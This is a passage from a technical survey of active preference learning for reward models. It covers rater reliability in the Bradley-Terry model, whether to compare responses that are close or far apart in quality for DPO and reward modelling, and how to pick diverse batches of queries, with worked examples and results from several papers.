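Information gain can subtract only the noise that the choice model predicts. The usual way to adjust that prediction is the rationality coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

At $\beta = 0$, the person picks between the two options at random. As $\beta$ grows, they pick the better option more reliably. When the options differ by one point, the chance of a correct answer is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 4$.

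Suppose the true value is 1 but the system assumes 4. The table-cleaning robot again starts with two equally likely reward functions, and the owner twice prefers the fast clip to the careful one. The posterior for "speed" should be 88%, but the system calculates 99.97%. An owner who cares about the glasses would give two wrong answers in a row about 7% of the time, and the robot would then be almost certain of the wrong reward function and calculate little value in asking again.

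The error also changes which queries the system asks. Take four equally likely reward functions and two candidate pairs:

- In the close pair, two reward functions put the first option one point ahead and two put it one point behind.
- In the distant pair, three put the first option two points ahead and one puts it two points behind.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Close pair (bits) | Distant pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
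| 1 | 0.160 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.807 |

A system that overestimates $\beta$ chooses the close pair, so it asks harder questions and then gives the answers too much weight. If it underestimates $\beta$, it favours obvious comparisons and asks for confirmation it doesn't need.

The true value of $\beta$ is hard to find, because doubling it and halving all the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating it requires calibration queries with known true rewards, which most tasks don't have. If the designer fixes the scale of the rewards, the system can learn $\beta$ along with them. Bıyık and colleagues derive two scores for this case. The first counts only information about the reward, but it needs a separate set of sampled reward functions for each possible noise level. The second takes much less computation but also counts information about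 the noise, so it may choose queries that teach the system about the person instead of the reward.

A single value for a person's accuracy may not even hold throughout one session. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often become more accurate as they get used to a task, then less accurate as they tire or get bored. Some mistakes are also systematic. When people compare language-model responses, they tend to favour assertive ones over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. People may give such answers easily and consistently, so the query would score well on information gain, and repeating it wouldn't correct the error.

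### What a perfectly consistent answer hides

Some noise in people's answers is useful, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly a person prefers one option. If people choose A over B in 73% of comparisons and B over C in 95%, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's reward about one point above B's, and B's about three points above C's. If people made no mistakes, they would choose A over B and B over C every time, and their choices would show only the order.

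The size of the differences between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. With these rewards, a robot should prefer a certain B to an even chance of A or C, because the gamble is worth one point less on average. If the differences were swapped, the gamble would be better.

The same effect appears in D-optimal design. Multiplying the reward difference by $\beta$ is equivalent to multiplying the feature difference $x$ by $\beta$, so the growth factor becomes

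$$1 + \beta^2 p(1-p)\,x^{\top}M^{-1}x$$

where $p$ now also depends on $\beta$. For a pair with a predicted difference of one point, $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ is 0.20 at $\beta = 1$, reaches a maximum of 0.44 near $\beta = 2.4$, and falls to 0.17 at $\beta = 5$. A very reliable person's answer to such a pair is so predictable that it adds little to the estimate. For a toss-up, however, more reliability is always better.

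Mistakes in a person's answers are evidence of strength of preference only if they become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. If someone clicks at random one time in ten regardless of the options, those clicks provide no information about how strongly the person prefers one to the other.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people are available, their reliability can vary with the subject. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gave each teacher a $\beta$ that depends on the query. It used four synthetic teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, to train PEBBLE on two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. For each query, the system picked either a random teacher or the one with the highest $\beta$.

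They also varied how the system chose its queries. If the two clips come from different regions, every teacher may be unreliable, as when a chef and a driving instructor have to compare a meal with a parking manoeuvre. One rule therefore picked pairs of similar clips, and a hybrid rule combined similarity with disagreement among the reward models. The table shows the mean final reward over five runs, with standard deviations.

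| Teacher | Query rule | Cart and pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most reliable teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain on the cart task is less certain because the runs varied widely, and the differences between the query rules are too small to rank them. The system also knew each teacher's true $\beta$, so the results show the potential gain from choosing teachers well rather than the gain to expect from a practical method. Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose estimating expertise from how a teacher answers similar queries, but their early attempts suggested this would be hard.

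It can be better to choose the person and the query together. In the earlier D-optimal example, the robot knew four times as much about speed as about care. Suppose one housemate answers with $\beta = 3$ about speed and 0.5 about care, and another with $\beta = 1$ about both. For toss-ups, the growth factors are:

| Subject | First housemate | Second housemate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.56 | 1.06 |
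| Care | 1.06 | 1.25 |

A system that picks the subject first, assuming everyone has $\beta = 1$, will pick care and then the second housemate, for a factor of 1.25. A system that picks the subject and the housemate together will ask the first housemate about speed. After three such answers, asking the second housemate about care becomes the better choice.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies this idea to language models. It uses D-optimal design to select both the conversations and the people who judge them, and it models each person's reliability as varying with the context. It reports that this estimates rewards more accurately than selecting at random or selecting only the conversations or only the people, both in theory and in tests on simulations and existing preference datasets.

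### When people want different things

Using a reliability coefficient means assuming that people share one reward function and differ only in how accurately they report it. Agreement rates can't confirm this. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which researchers comparing summaries agreed 73% of the time. If all the pairs were alike, people who shared a preference and reported it correctly 84% of the time would agree at this rate. So would people who were perfectly consistent, if 84% of them preferred one kind of summary and 16% the other. Giving the same person the same query twice would help distinguish these cases.

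A system that assumes everyone shares the same reward will treat the 16% as unreliable and give them a low $\beta$. Since the growth factor depends on $\beta^2$, the system will then stop asking them, and their share of the training data will fall below their share of the population.

Asking everyone equally often doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose seven of ten owners always prefer the fast clip and three always prefer the careful one. A single reward fitted to their answers puts the fast clip 0.85 points ahead, a mild preference that none of the ten holds. More answers will only make the system more certain of that figure. Learning a separate reward for each owner avoids this but takes more answers, and someone must still decide how much weight to give the three owners against the seven.

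## Should the two options be close in quality or far apart?

Research from 2026 supports both close pairs and pairs that are far apart in quality. People struggle to choose between two responses that are almost equally good, but the reward model can't predict their choice either. They choose easily when one response is much better, though the answer may be obvious in advance. The two sides disagree mainly about the gap, which is the difference in predicted reward between the two options, and both count uncertainty in a query's favour.

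### The case for close pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts with a fixed pool of response pairs and aims to predict the better response in every pair. For each pair, the system has an estimated gap in quality and a confidence interval around it. Suppose one pair has an estimate of 2 and an interval from 0.5 to 3.5, while another has an estimate of 0.1 and an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is nearly four times as wide, but it lies wholly above zero, so the first response is better if the true gap is anywhere in that range. The second interval includes zero, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun's method would therefore ask about the second pair, whereas G-optimal design, a classical method that targets the widest interval, would ask about the first.

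Their design objective divides the width of each interval by the size of the true gap. Let $x$ be the difference in features between the two responses, $\theta^*$ the true reward weights, and $\lambda_x$ the share of labels that goes to each pair. The ideal shares are those that solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{x}\ \frac{\sqrt{x^{\top}H_\lambda^{-1}x}}{|x^{\top}\theta^*|}, \qquad H_\lambda = \sum_x \lambda_x\,p_x(1-p_x)\,xx^{\top}$$

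The numerator is proportional to the width of the interval, and the denominator is the true gap. G-optimal design has no denominator. Zhao and Jun divide by the gap because the predicted winner is right whenever the error in the estimate is smaller than the true gap. If the gap is half as large, the interval has to be half as wide, which takes about four times as many labels.

The saving can be large when only a few pairs are close. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each depending on its own feature, all with a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. G-optimal design queries all the pairs almost equally often until it has settled the hardest pair, so the number of labels grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. If a rule stops querying settled pairs, the number grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With ten pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions come to 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants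 and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm doesn't know the true gaps, so it estimates them in rounds. After a warm-up, in each round it computes the best shares from its current estimates, asks the queries, drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold. At the end, it asks all the queries from these rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new answers alone. It does this because the confidence interval is valid only if the choice of queries didn't depend on the answers used to fit the model.

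Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the final model predicts the better response in every pair. The main term in the number of labels is the square of the minimised ratio. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no method that is reliable on all such problems can reduce that term by more than a constant factor and logarithmic factors. The constant is about 2.8 if no true gap exceeds 3.

The guarantee holds only if the reward is linear in known features, the pool has no exact ties, and repeated queries get independent answers. The other terms can also be very large. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of up to 1 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 6.5 million labels for the warm-up alone. In a synthetic test of that size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels.

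They also propose a much simpler greedy rule. It selects the pair with the highest $D - m$ for the next query, where $m$ is the size of the estimated gap and $D$ is how far the interval extends on each side. This difference is positive only if the interval includes zero. The two pairs above score 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a linear reward head on features from Google's small Gemma 2 model, using batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately when the greedy rule selected the queries than when random selection, D-optimal design or any of three other methods did. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest estimated gap and ignores the interval,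 started slowly but nearly caught up.

The reward heads also had to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models judged the choices and gave those of the greedy rule's head the highest average scores, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

The synthetic test shows why a small gap isn't enough. It had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all had small gaps and nearly the same feature differences. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and learned little about the other features. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

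### The case for distant pairs

Melikidze and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for training a language model with DPO. They build on Geng and colleagues' 2025 delta learning hypothesis, which is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for preference training than how good either response is.

Their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, processes prompts in batches of 64:

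1. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families each write a response to every prompt. The models range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so quality varies widely.
2. An ensemble of small reward heads predicts a reward for each response. The upper and lower bounds are the ensemble's mean plus and minus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. A selector uses these bounds to choose two of the 30 responses.
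4. A judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the new labels together with earlier ones.

The InfoMax selector picks the pair with the widest interval for the probability that one response beats the other. DeltaUCB, one of two new selectors, picks the pair with the highest upper bound on that probability, so it favours pairs in which one response could be far better. The other new selector, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random reward for each response from between that response's bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest, whereas ordinary double Thompson sampling picks the highest both times.

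DeltaUCB ranks pairs by $D + m$, while the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun ranks them by $D - m$. Both favour pairs with high uncertainty $D$, but a large gap $m$ raises a pair's score under DeltaUCB and lowers it under the greedy rule. InfoMax falls between them. It measures uncertainty as a width in probabilities, which can vary little near 0 or 1, so a large gap lowers the score. Given the same three example pairs, each rule chooses a different one.

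| Pair | Estimated gap $m$ | Uncertainty $D$ | Greedy rule, $D-m$ | InfoMax | DeltaUCB, $D+m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1.2 | **1.0** | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| Uncertain | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | **0.59** | 3.5 |
| Distant | 4.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.04 | **5.0** |

Melikidze and colleagues compared the selectors by using each one to build a dataset from the same set of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset in two ways. One used DPO to produce a language model, which they tested on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended replies. The other produced a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a standard set of comparisons. The table gives the judge's average scores for the selected responses and the gains over the untrained model, whose scores were 0.506 and 0.290.

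| Selector | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
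| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The selectors in the last two rows didn't use the ensemble. One had the judge score all 30 responses, then paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The other always paired a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion version and assumed the larger model's response was better, so it needed no labels.

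After DPO, every method that selected pairs with a large quality gap did far better than random selection, and those that chose closer pairs did worse. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or InfoMax. About half of DRTS's average gain came from open-ended replies. Without them, DRTS still gained 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection and 0.016 for InfoMax.

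The results for reward models are less clear. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference of 0.02 as significant on RewardBench 2, so DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection, while InfoMax's lead of 0.019 is just too small. But when they repeated the two new selectors with five random seeds, the average gains were only 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection, which they didn't repeat in the same way. The gains after DPO held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

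The comparison also doesn't show how much uncertainty contributed. Taking the best and worst of all 30 responses doesn't use uncertainty, and its gain of 0.111 after DPO falls between the two five-seed averages. DRTS and DeltaUCB achieved about the same result with two judged responses per prompt instead of 30, but a single reward model might have found the large gaps as well as an ensemble did.

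### Two poor options

Gap-seeking selectors deliberately include a poor response. A related, older concern is that comparing two poor behaviours teaches a system little, as Katz and colleagues argued in 2021. If a robot asks its owner to compare dropping a plate with throwing it, the answer may show that throwing is worse without showing how to carry a plate. For this reason, some acquisition functions take trajectory quality into account.

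How serious this concern is depends on the reward model. If the reward is linear in known features, comparing two poor behaviours can determine the weights as precisely as comparing two good ones. But a neural network may learn to distinguish bad responses from each other without getting any better at distinguishing good ones.

InfoMax's result seems to confirm the concern, but low quality alone can't account for it. InfoMax chose the weakest winners and had the smallest gain after DPO. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the ensemble had little uncertainty about recent large models because they nearly always scored well, while smaller models were erratic. Double Thompson sampling also chose responses that were close in quality, but both were strong. Its gain was only 0.007 higher than InfoMax's, below the paper's 0.008 threshold for significance.

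A test with smaller pools of models supports this reading. When DRTS could choose only among responses from the 15 largest models, the results after DPO were much worse than with all 30. The 15 smallest models gave reasonably good results, and a pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with the full pool. A poor response is evidently useful as the losing side of a comparison if the other response is clearly better.

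### Prompts whose responses differ

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to choosing prompts. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and a reward model predicts the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. Preference variance is the average over all pairs of

$$\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

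A prompt's preference variance ranges from 0 to 0.25. If the prompt has two responses, the variance is 0.053 when their rewards differ by 1 and 0.205 when they differ by 3. For the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", nearly every response says yes, so the variance is close to zero.

Preference variance is calculated from one reward model's predictions about many pairs, unlike the variance used to measure disagreement among reward models. Preference variance is highest when the model is confident of the winner in most pairs, so choosing queries with high preference variance is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

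Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using preference variance. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, where the probabilities come from the language model's own implied rewards. As stated, this can't hold at the start of DPO, because every implied reward is zero, so every prompt has zero preference variance, yet the first updates are not zero. A second theorem allows for a separate reward model by adding error terms, which can be large at that stage. The experiments are therefore better evidence for using preference variance than the proof is.

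In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies.

| Model | Prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
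| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The half of the prompts with the highest preference variance always did best, although the lead over random selection ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points. For each prompt, the training pair was the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, so prompts with high preference variance also supplied pairs with large gaps. Selecting prompts by preference variance still did slightly better than selecting them by the largest gap. Guo and colleagues say that this advantage grows when the reward model is small and unreliable, but on both datasets the advantage in adjusted win rate was largest with the medium-sized reward model.

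They also report that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. The experiment had no random 10% for comparison, so the result might partly reflect how little DPO gains from more data of this kind. Guo and colleagues say the labels came from humans, whereas Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with a judge model scoring the responses.

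### A criterion based on the final policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive their criterion from how good the model will be after DPO. The measure of success is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their argument has three steps:

1. Close to the best policy, the shortfall in this measure is roughly $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ is the error in the parameters. The matrix $I$ measures how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. In a linear model, it is the covariance of the features across the responses the policy would write.
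2. After $n$ labels, the covariance of the error is roughly $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the selected pairs.
3. The expected shortfall is therefore roughly $\mathrm{tr}(I\,\Sigma^{-1})/n$, so the best selection has the smallest trace.

Suppose the policy's responses have variance 4 in speed and 1 in care, and each query compares two responses that differ by one unit in one of these features. If a share $s$ of the queries concerns speed, the trace is $4/s + 1/(1-s)$, which is smallest, at 9, when $s = 2/3$. An equal split, which D-optimal design would choose if both answers to every query were equally likely, gives 10.

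Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall that both contain this trace and differ only by constants. The ideal design depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so they use the original model in its place. This is a good approximation if preference training doesn't move the policy far.

In a linear model, the criterion depends on the difference in features and not on the gap in reward. The gap still matters, because the information from a pair's answers also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 for a tie to 0.045 for a gap of 3. The proofs assume bounded rewards, which keeps this factor within fixed limits, and the constants absorb it. The bounds are therefore too coarse to show whether close or distant pairs are better.

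In simulations that matched the theory, the practical design did almost as well as the ideal one and better than random pairs. The worst method compared the responses that the original model was most likely to write. Han and colleagues then used 175 labels to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Their selection gave higher reward for the same amount of change to the model. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4.1 preferred that model's responses to the dataset's own more often when their criterion had selected the data. Both language-model experiments compared the criterion with an arbitrary choice of pairs, so the results don't show whether it beats a preference for close pairs or large gaps.

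### How much of the disagreement is real

Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "close". Two responses can have nearly equal rewards because they are almost identical, or because their differences cancel out, as when one robot is fast and careless and another is slow and careful. Comparing almost identical responses reveals little. Suppose a pair differs in only one feature, with a weight of 1, so a difference of $m$ in the feature produces a reward gap of $m$. The information about the weight is then $m^2p(1-p)$, which follows the same curve as $\beta^2p(1-p)$ did for a person's reliability. It is highest for a gap of about 2.4, where the better option wins about 92% of the time. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun partly accounts for near-duplicates, because they have narrow intervals as well as small gaps.

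The goals also differ. When the aim is to classify every pair, an error on a close pair counts as much as an error on any other pair. If no other comparison gives information about a pair, measuring a true gap of 0.05 precisely enough to be two standard errors from zero takes about 6,400 answers, while a gap of 1 takes about 20. A policy that picks the worse response loses 0.05 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Zhao and Jun defend their goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all the responses, not only find the best one. They leave open how much their method improves the language model that is eventually trained.

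Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train both a policy and a reward model, and the results depended heavily on the goal. Pairing the large Qwen with the small one gave the largest gain after DPO but the smallest gain for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models need varied comparisons more than large gaps. The algorithm used to train the policy also mattered. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets.

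A short calculation shows why DPO benefits from large gaps. Let $q$ be the true probability that the first response wins and $p$ the probability according to DPO's implied reward. Since DPO weights each update by the probability it gave to the losing response, the average push towards the first response is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p = q - p$$

At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair. If the true gap is 3, then $q$ is 0.95, and the average push is 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the gap is 0.2, the average push is only 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.50, so it takes about 100 such labels for the average to be one standard error from zero. Each label on a close pair changes the model a good deal, but in a nearly random direction.

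The formula also fits an untested explanation for why Oh and colleagues' selector did worse than random selection, which is that the pairs it chose may have received little weight in the DPO update. That selector measured the gap by DPO's implied reward. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model, so they can find pairs that have a clear winner under that model but that the policy does not yet reflect.

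Another difference is whether the label is meant to train the reward model or the policy. The ensemble of Melikidze and colleagues used features from a strong existing reward model, so it could probably predict the judge's answer on many pairs with a large gap in quality. Those answers gave the ensemble little new information, but the pairs were still good training data for the policy. The Qwen pairs are the clearest example, since they produced the largest gain without any labels. This suggests asking people about pairs that the reward model can't predict, and using the model's own predictions to label pairs that are far apart for the policy. Ji and colleagues' ADPO takes a similar approach, but it uses the policy's implied reward both to choose which pairs to ask about and to label the rest.

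### What is still unreconciled

Label noise is the most obvious explanation for the remaining conflict, but the evidence for it is mixed. Melikidze and colleagues argue that large gaps give a cleaner training signal. Zhao and Jun's theory, by contrast, allows the system to repeat a query until the noise averages out. Yet their greedy rule also did best on Anthropic's data, where each pair has only one recorded answer. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the judge scores each response separately, so asking again would mostly repeat its errors, not average them out. On an existing preference dataset, the judge agreed with the recorded choice 76.7% of the time.

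The two studies also selected queries from different pools. Zhao and Jun started with two responses to each prompt and chose which prompts to ask about. Melikidze and colleagues queried every prompt once and chose which two of its 30 responses to compare. Many of those responses came from models far stronger than the one being trained, so when a pair was far apart in quality, the winner was often better than anything that model could have written. It is unclear whether large gaps would help as much if the model had to learn from its own responses, which tend to be closer in quality.

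None of the four studies compares a rule that favours close pairs with one that favours distant pairs on the same pool and for the same purpose. A simple test could rank pairs by $D + c\,m$, where $c = -1$ gives the greedy rule, $c = 0$ uses uncertainty alone and $c = 1$ gives DeltaUCB. Training both a reward model and a policy at each value of $c$, with people answering the queries, would show whether the best value depends on the goal.

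## How is a batch of queries chosen when several criteria matter at once?

Rules such as $D-m$ and $D+m$ score one query at a time, and they work best if the system updates its beliefs after every answer. Few language-model systems do this, because retraining a large reward model after every answer would take too long, and a company with twenty labellers needs twenty questions ready at once. Asghari and colleagues gathered 64 answers between updates, and Cercola and colleagues gathered 200. Such systems therefore pick a whole batch from the same set of beliefs, and the ten highest-scoring queries may all be versions of one question.

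### What a repeated query is worth

The six queries from the earlier example show how much a repeat loses. For two queries, the information gain is the entropy of the pair of answers minus the noise expected in each answer:

$$\text{information gain}(q_1,q_2) = H(q_1,q_2) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h\big(p_i^{(1)}\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h\big(p_i^{(2)}\big)$$

This assumes that the two answers are independent once the reward function is known.

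Suppose the batch contains query B twice. The person picks the first option both times with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 under w1 or w2, and 0.05² = 0.0025 under w3 or w4. The average is 0.4525, which is also the probability that the person picks the second option both times. Each of the two mixed results has probability 0.0475. The entropy of these four results is 1.453 bits, and subtracting 0.286 bits of noise for each of the two answers leaves 0.880 bits.

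Now suppose the batch contains B and F. They split the four reward functions into different pairs, so the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to the other. Each of the four results has a probability of 25%, so their entropy is 2 bits. Subtracting 0.286 bits for B and 0.722 for F leaves 0.992 bits.

| Second query | Gain if asked alone (bits) | Gain of the batch with B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
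| B again | 0.714 | 0.880 |
| D | 0.154 | 0.772 |
| E | 0.254 | 0.880 |
| F | 0.278 | 0.992 |

F is the best query to pair with B, even though it scores well under half as much. Further repeats of B don't close the gap quickly. B can never yield more than 1 bit, however often it is asked, because it only distinguishes one pair of reward functions from the other pair. Asking it four times yields 0.982 bits. Even these figures overstate the value of repetition, because a person who sees the same two clips again will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, in which case the second answer adds nothing.

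A system that asks one question at a time avoids the problem without a special rule, because B's score drops to 0.167 bits as soon as the answer arrives. In a batch, the system chooses every query before it receives any answers.

### Why the best batch is out of reach

Searching every possible batch for the one with the highest joint information gain is impractical even for a small problem, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) shows. The paper starts with 500,000 candidate queries and keeps only the 200 with the highest individual information gain. There are still about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ ways to pick ten of them. At a million batches per second, checking them all would take about 700 years, and each check has to average over 1,024 combinations of answers.

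A natural shortcut is to build the batch one query at a time, always adding the query with the highest gain given the ones already in it. This rule would pick B and then F. But calculating that gain requires averaging over every combination of answers to the queries already in the batch, and the number of combinations doubles with each addition, passing a million at the twentieth query. According to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, even greedy approximations of this kind are impractical for language models. Practical methods instead score each query alone and add some easily computed measure of how much the queries differ.

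### Clusters and elimination

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe each query by the difference in features between its two trajectories. Queries with nearly equal differences ask nearly the same thing. From 500,000 random pairs, the system keeps the 200 with the highest volume-removal scores, then reduces them to a batch of ten in one of four ways:

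- Top scores: take the ten highest and ignore similarity.
- Medoids: group the 200 into ten clusters and take the most central query of each. (A medoid is always an actual member of its cluster, whereas an average of the members might correspond to no pair of trajectories that the robot can produce.)
- Boundary medoids: do the same, but only with queries on the outer edge of the cloud of points, which lie further apart.
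- Successive elimination: find the two most similar queries, drop the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain.

On an abstract dynamical system with noisy simulated answers, taking the top-scoring queries did worst and successive elimination did best. The other three methods all did significantly better than taking the top-scoring queries, but the differences among them were mostly too small to be sure of. Choosing queries one at a time did even better for the same number of answers, as expected from theory.

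Bıyık and Sadigh also extend the guarantee for volume removal to successive elimination, but the result is weak. The proof pessimistically assumes that only the top query in each batch contributes. With batches of ten, the guarantee for 95% therefore allows about 30 times as many queries as the best strategy, compared with three times for single queries. The guarantee doesn't show that diversity helps.

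### Determinantal point processes

The later paper replaces these rules of thumb with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the information gains of two queries, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ their feature differences. In the simplest setting, the weight of the pair is

$$g_1^2\,g_2^2\,(1-s^2), \qquad s = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

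The similarity $s$ is 1 for two queries with the same feature difference, which gives the pair a weight of zero, and $s$ approaches 0 as their feature differences move apart. For larger sets, the factor $1-s^2$ becomes the determinant of the similarity matrix. Finding the set with the highest weight is intractable, so the system adds queries one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the weight most.

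The width $\sigma$ determines how different two queries must be before the system treats them as separate questions. Suppose the pool contains B, F and a near-copy of B, and F is completely unlike B. B and F together have a weight of 0.714² × 0.278², or 0.039. B and its copy have a weight of 0.260 × (1 − s²), where s is their similarity, so the system chooses F over the copy only if s exceeds about 0.92. If $\sigma$ is too small, s will fall below that value and the system will choose both B and its copy.

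Biyik and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions and users who made no mistakes. After six batches of ten queries (nine batches for the lunar lander), the determinantal method had learned the weights significantly better than every other batch method on four tasks. Successive elimination did best on the fifth, the lunar lander. Medoids and top scores performed worst overall. Simulated annealing, a general search procedure, tried to maximise the true joint information in the same amount of computing time, but it did worse than a more thorough search of an approximate objective.

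Two queries can be far apart in feature space and still be redundant. Swapping the two clips in a query reverses the sign of its feature difference, so the original and swapped queries would count as very different, although their answers carry the same information. A designer can prevent this by putting the clips of every pair in a standard order, or by comparing each query with both orderings of the other.

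### Spreading the prompts

Language models have no short list of features such as speed and distance, but their internal vectors can play a similar role. The method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, called BAL-PM, adds two terms for each candidate. One is the information gain under an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. The other, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, estimates how much the prompt would increase the entropy of the set of prompts already chosen:

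$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large in sparse regions. The count $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of the prompt, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vector, and the digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. Each chosen prompt therefore lowers the scores of its neighbours. The system computes the information gains once per batch and updates only the counts after each pick, which takes very little computation.

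The pool was the same set of Reddit comparisons on which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from uncertainty. It has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so duplicates are common. When information gain alone chose the batches, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly selected queries. BAL-PM's batches had no repeated prompts for most of training. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection when tested on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer when tested on news articles, which the pool didn't contain. On the news articles, however, information gain alone also beat random selection.

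BAL-PM also did better than three methods that sample queries at random, favoring uncertain ones. Random sampling breaks up clusters of duplicates, but it doesn't direct the system to prompts unlike those it has already chosen. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the saving was still 31% to 33%, and plain information gain still performed poorly.

Redundancy may not explain Gleave and Irving's result, however, because their system chose each query from only 16 random comparisons, which should have limited duplicates. The BAL-PM experiments also measured how well the model predicted people's choices, not how good a language model trained with it would be. And the entropy term can favour prompts from which there is little to learn, since a nonsense prompt may lie in a sparse region just because it is unlike anything else.

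### Filters in sequence

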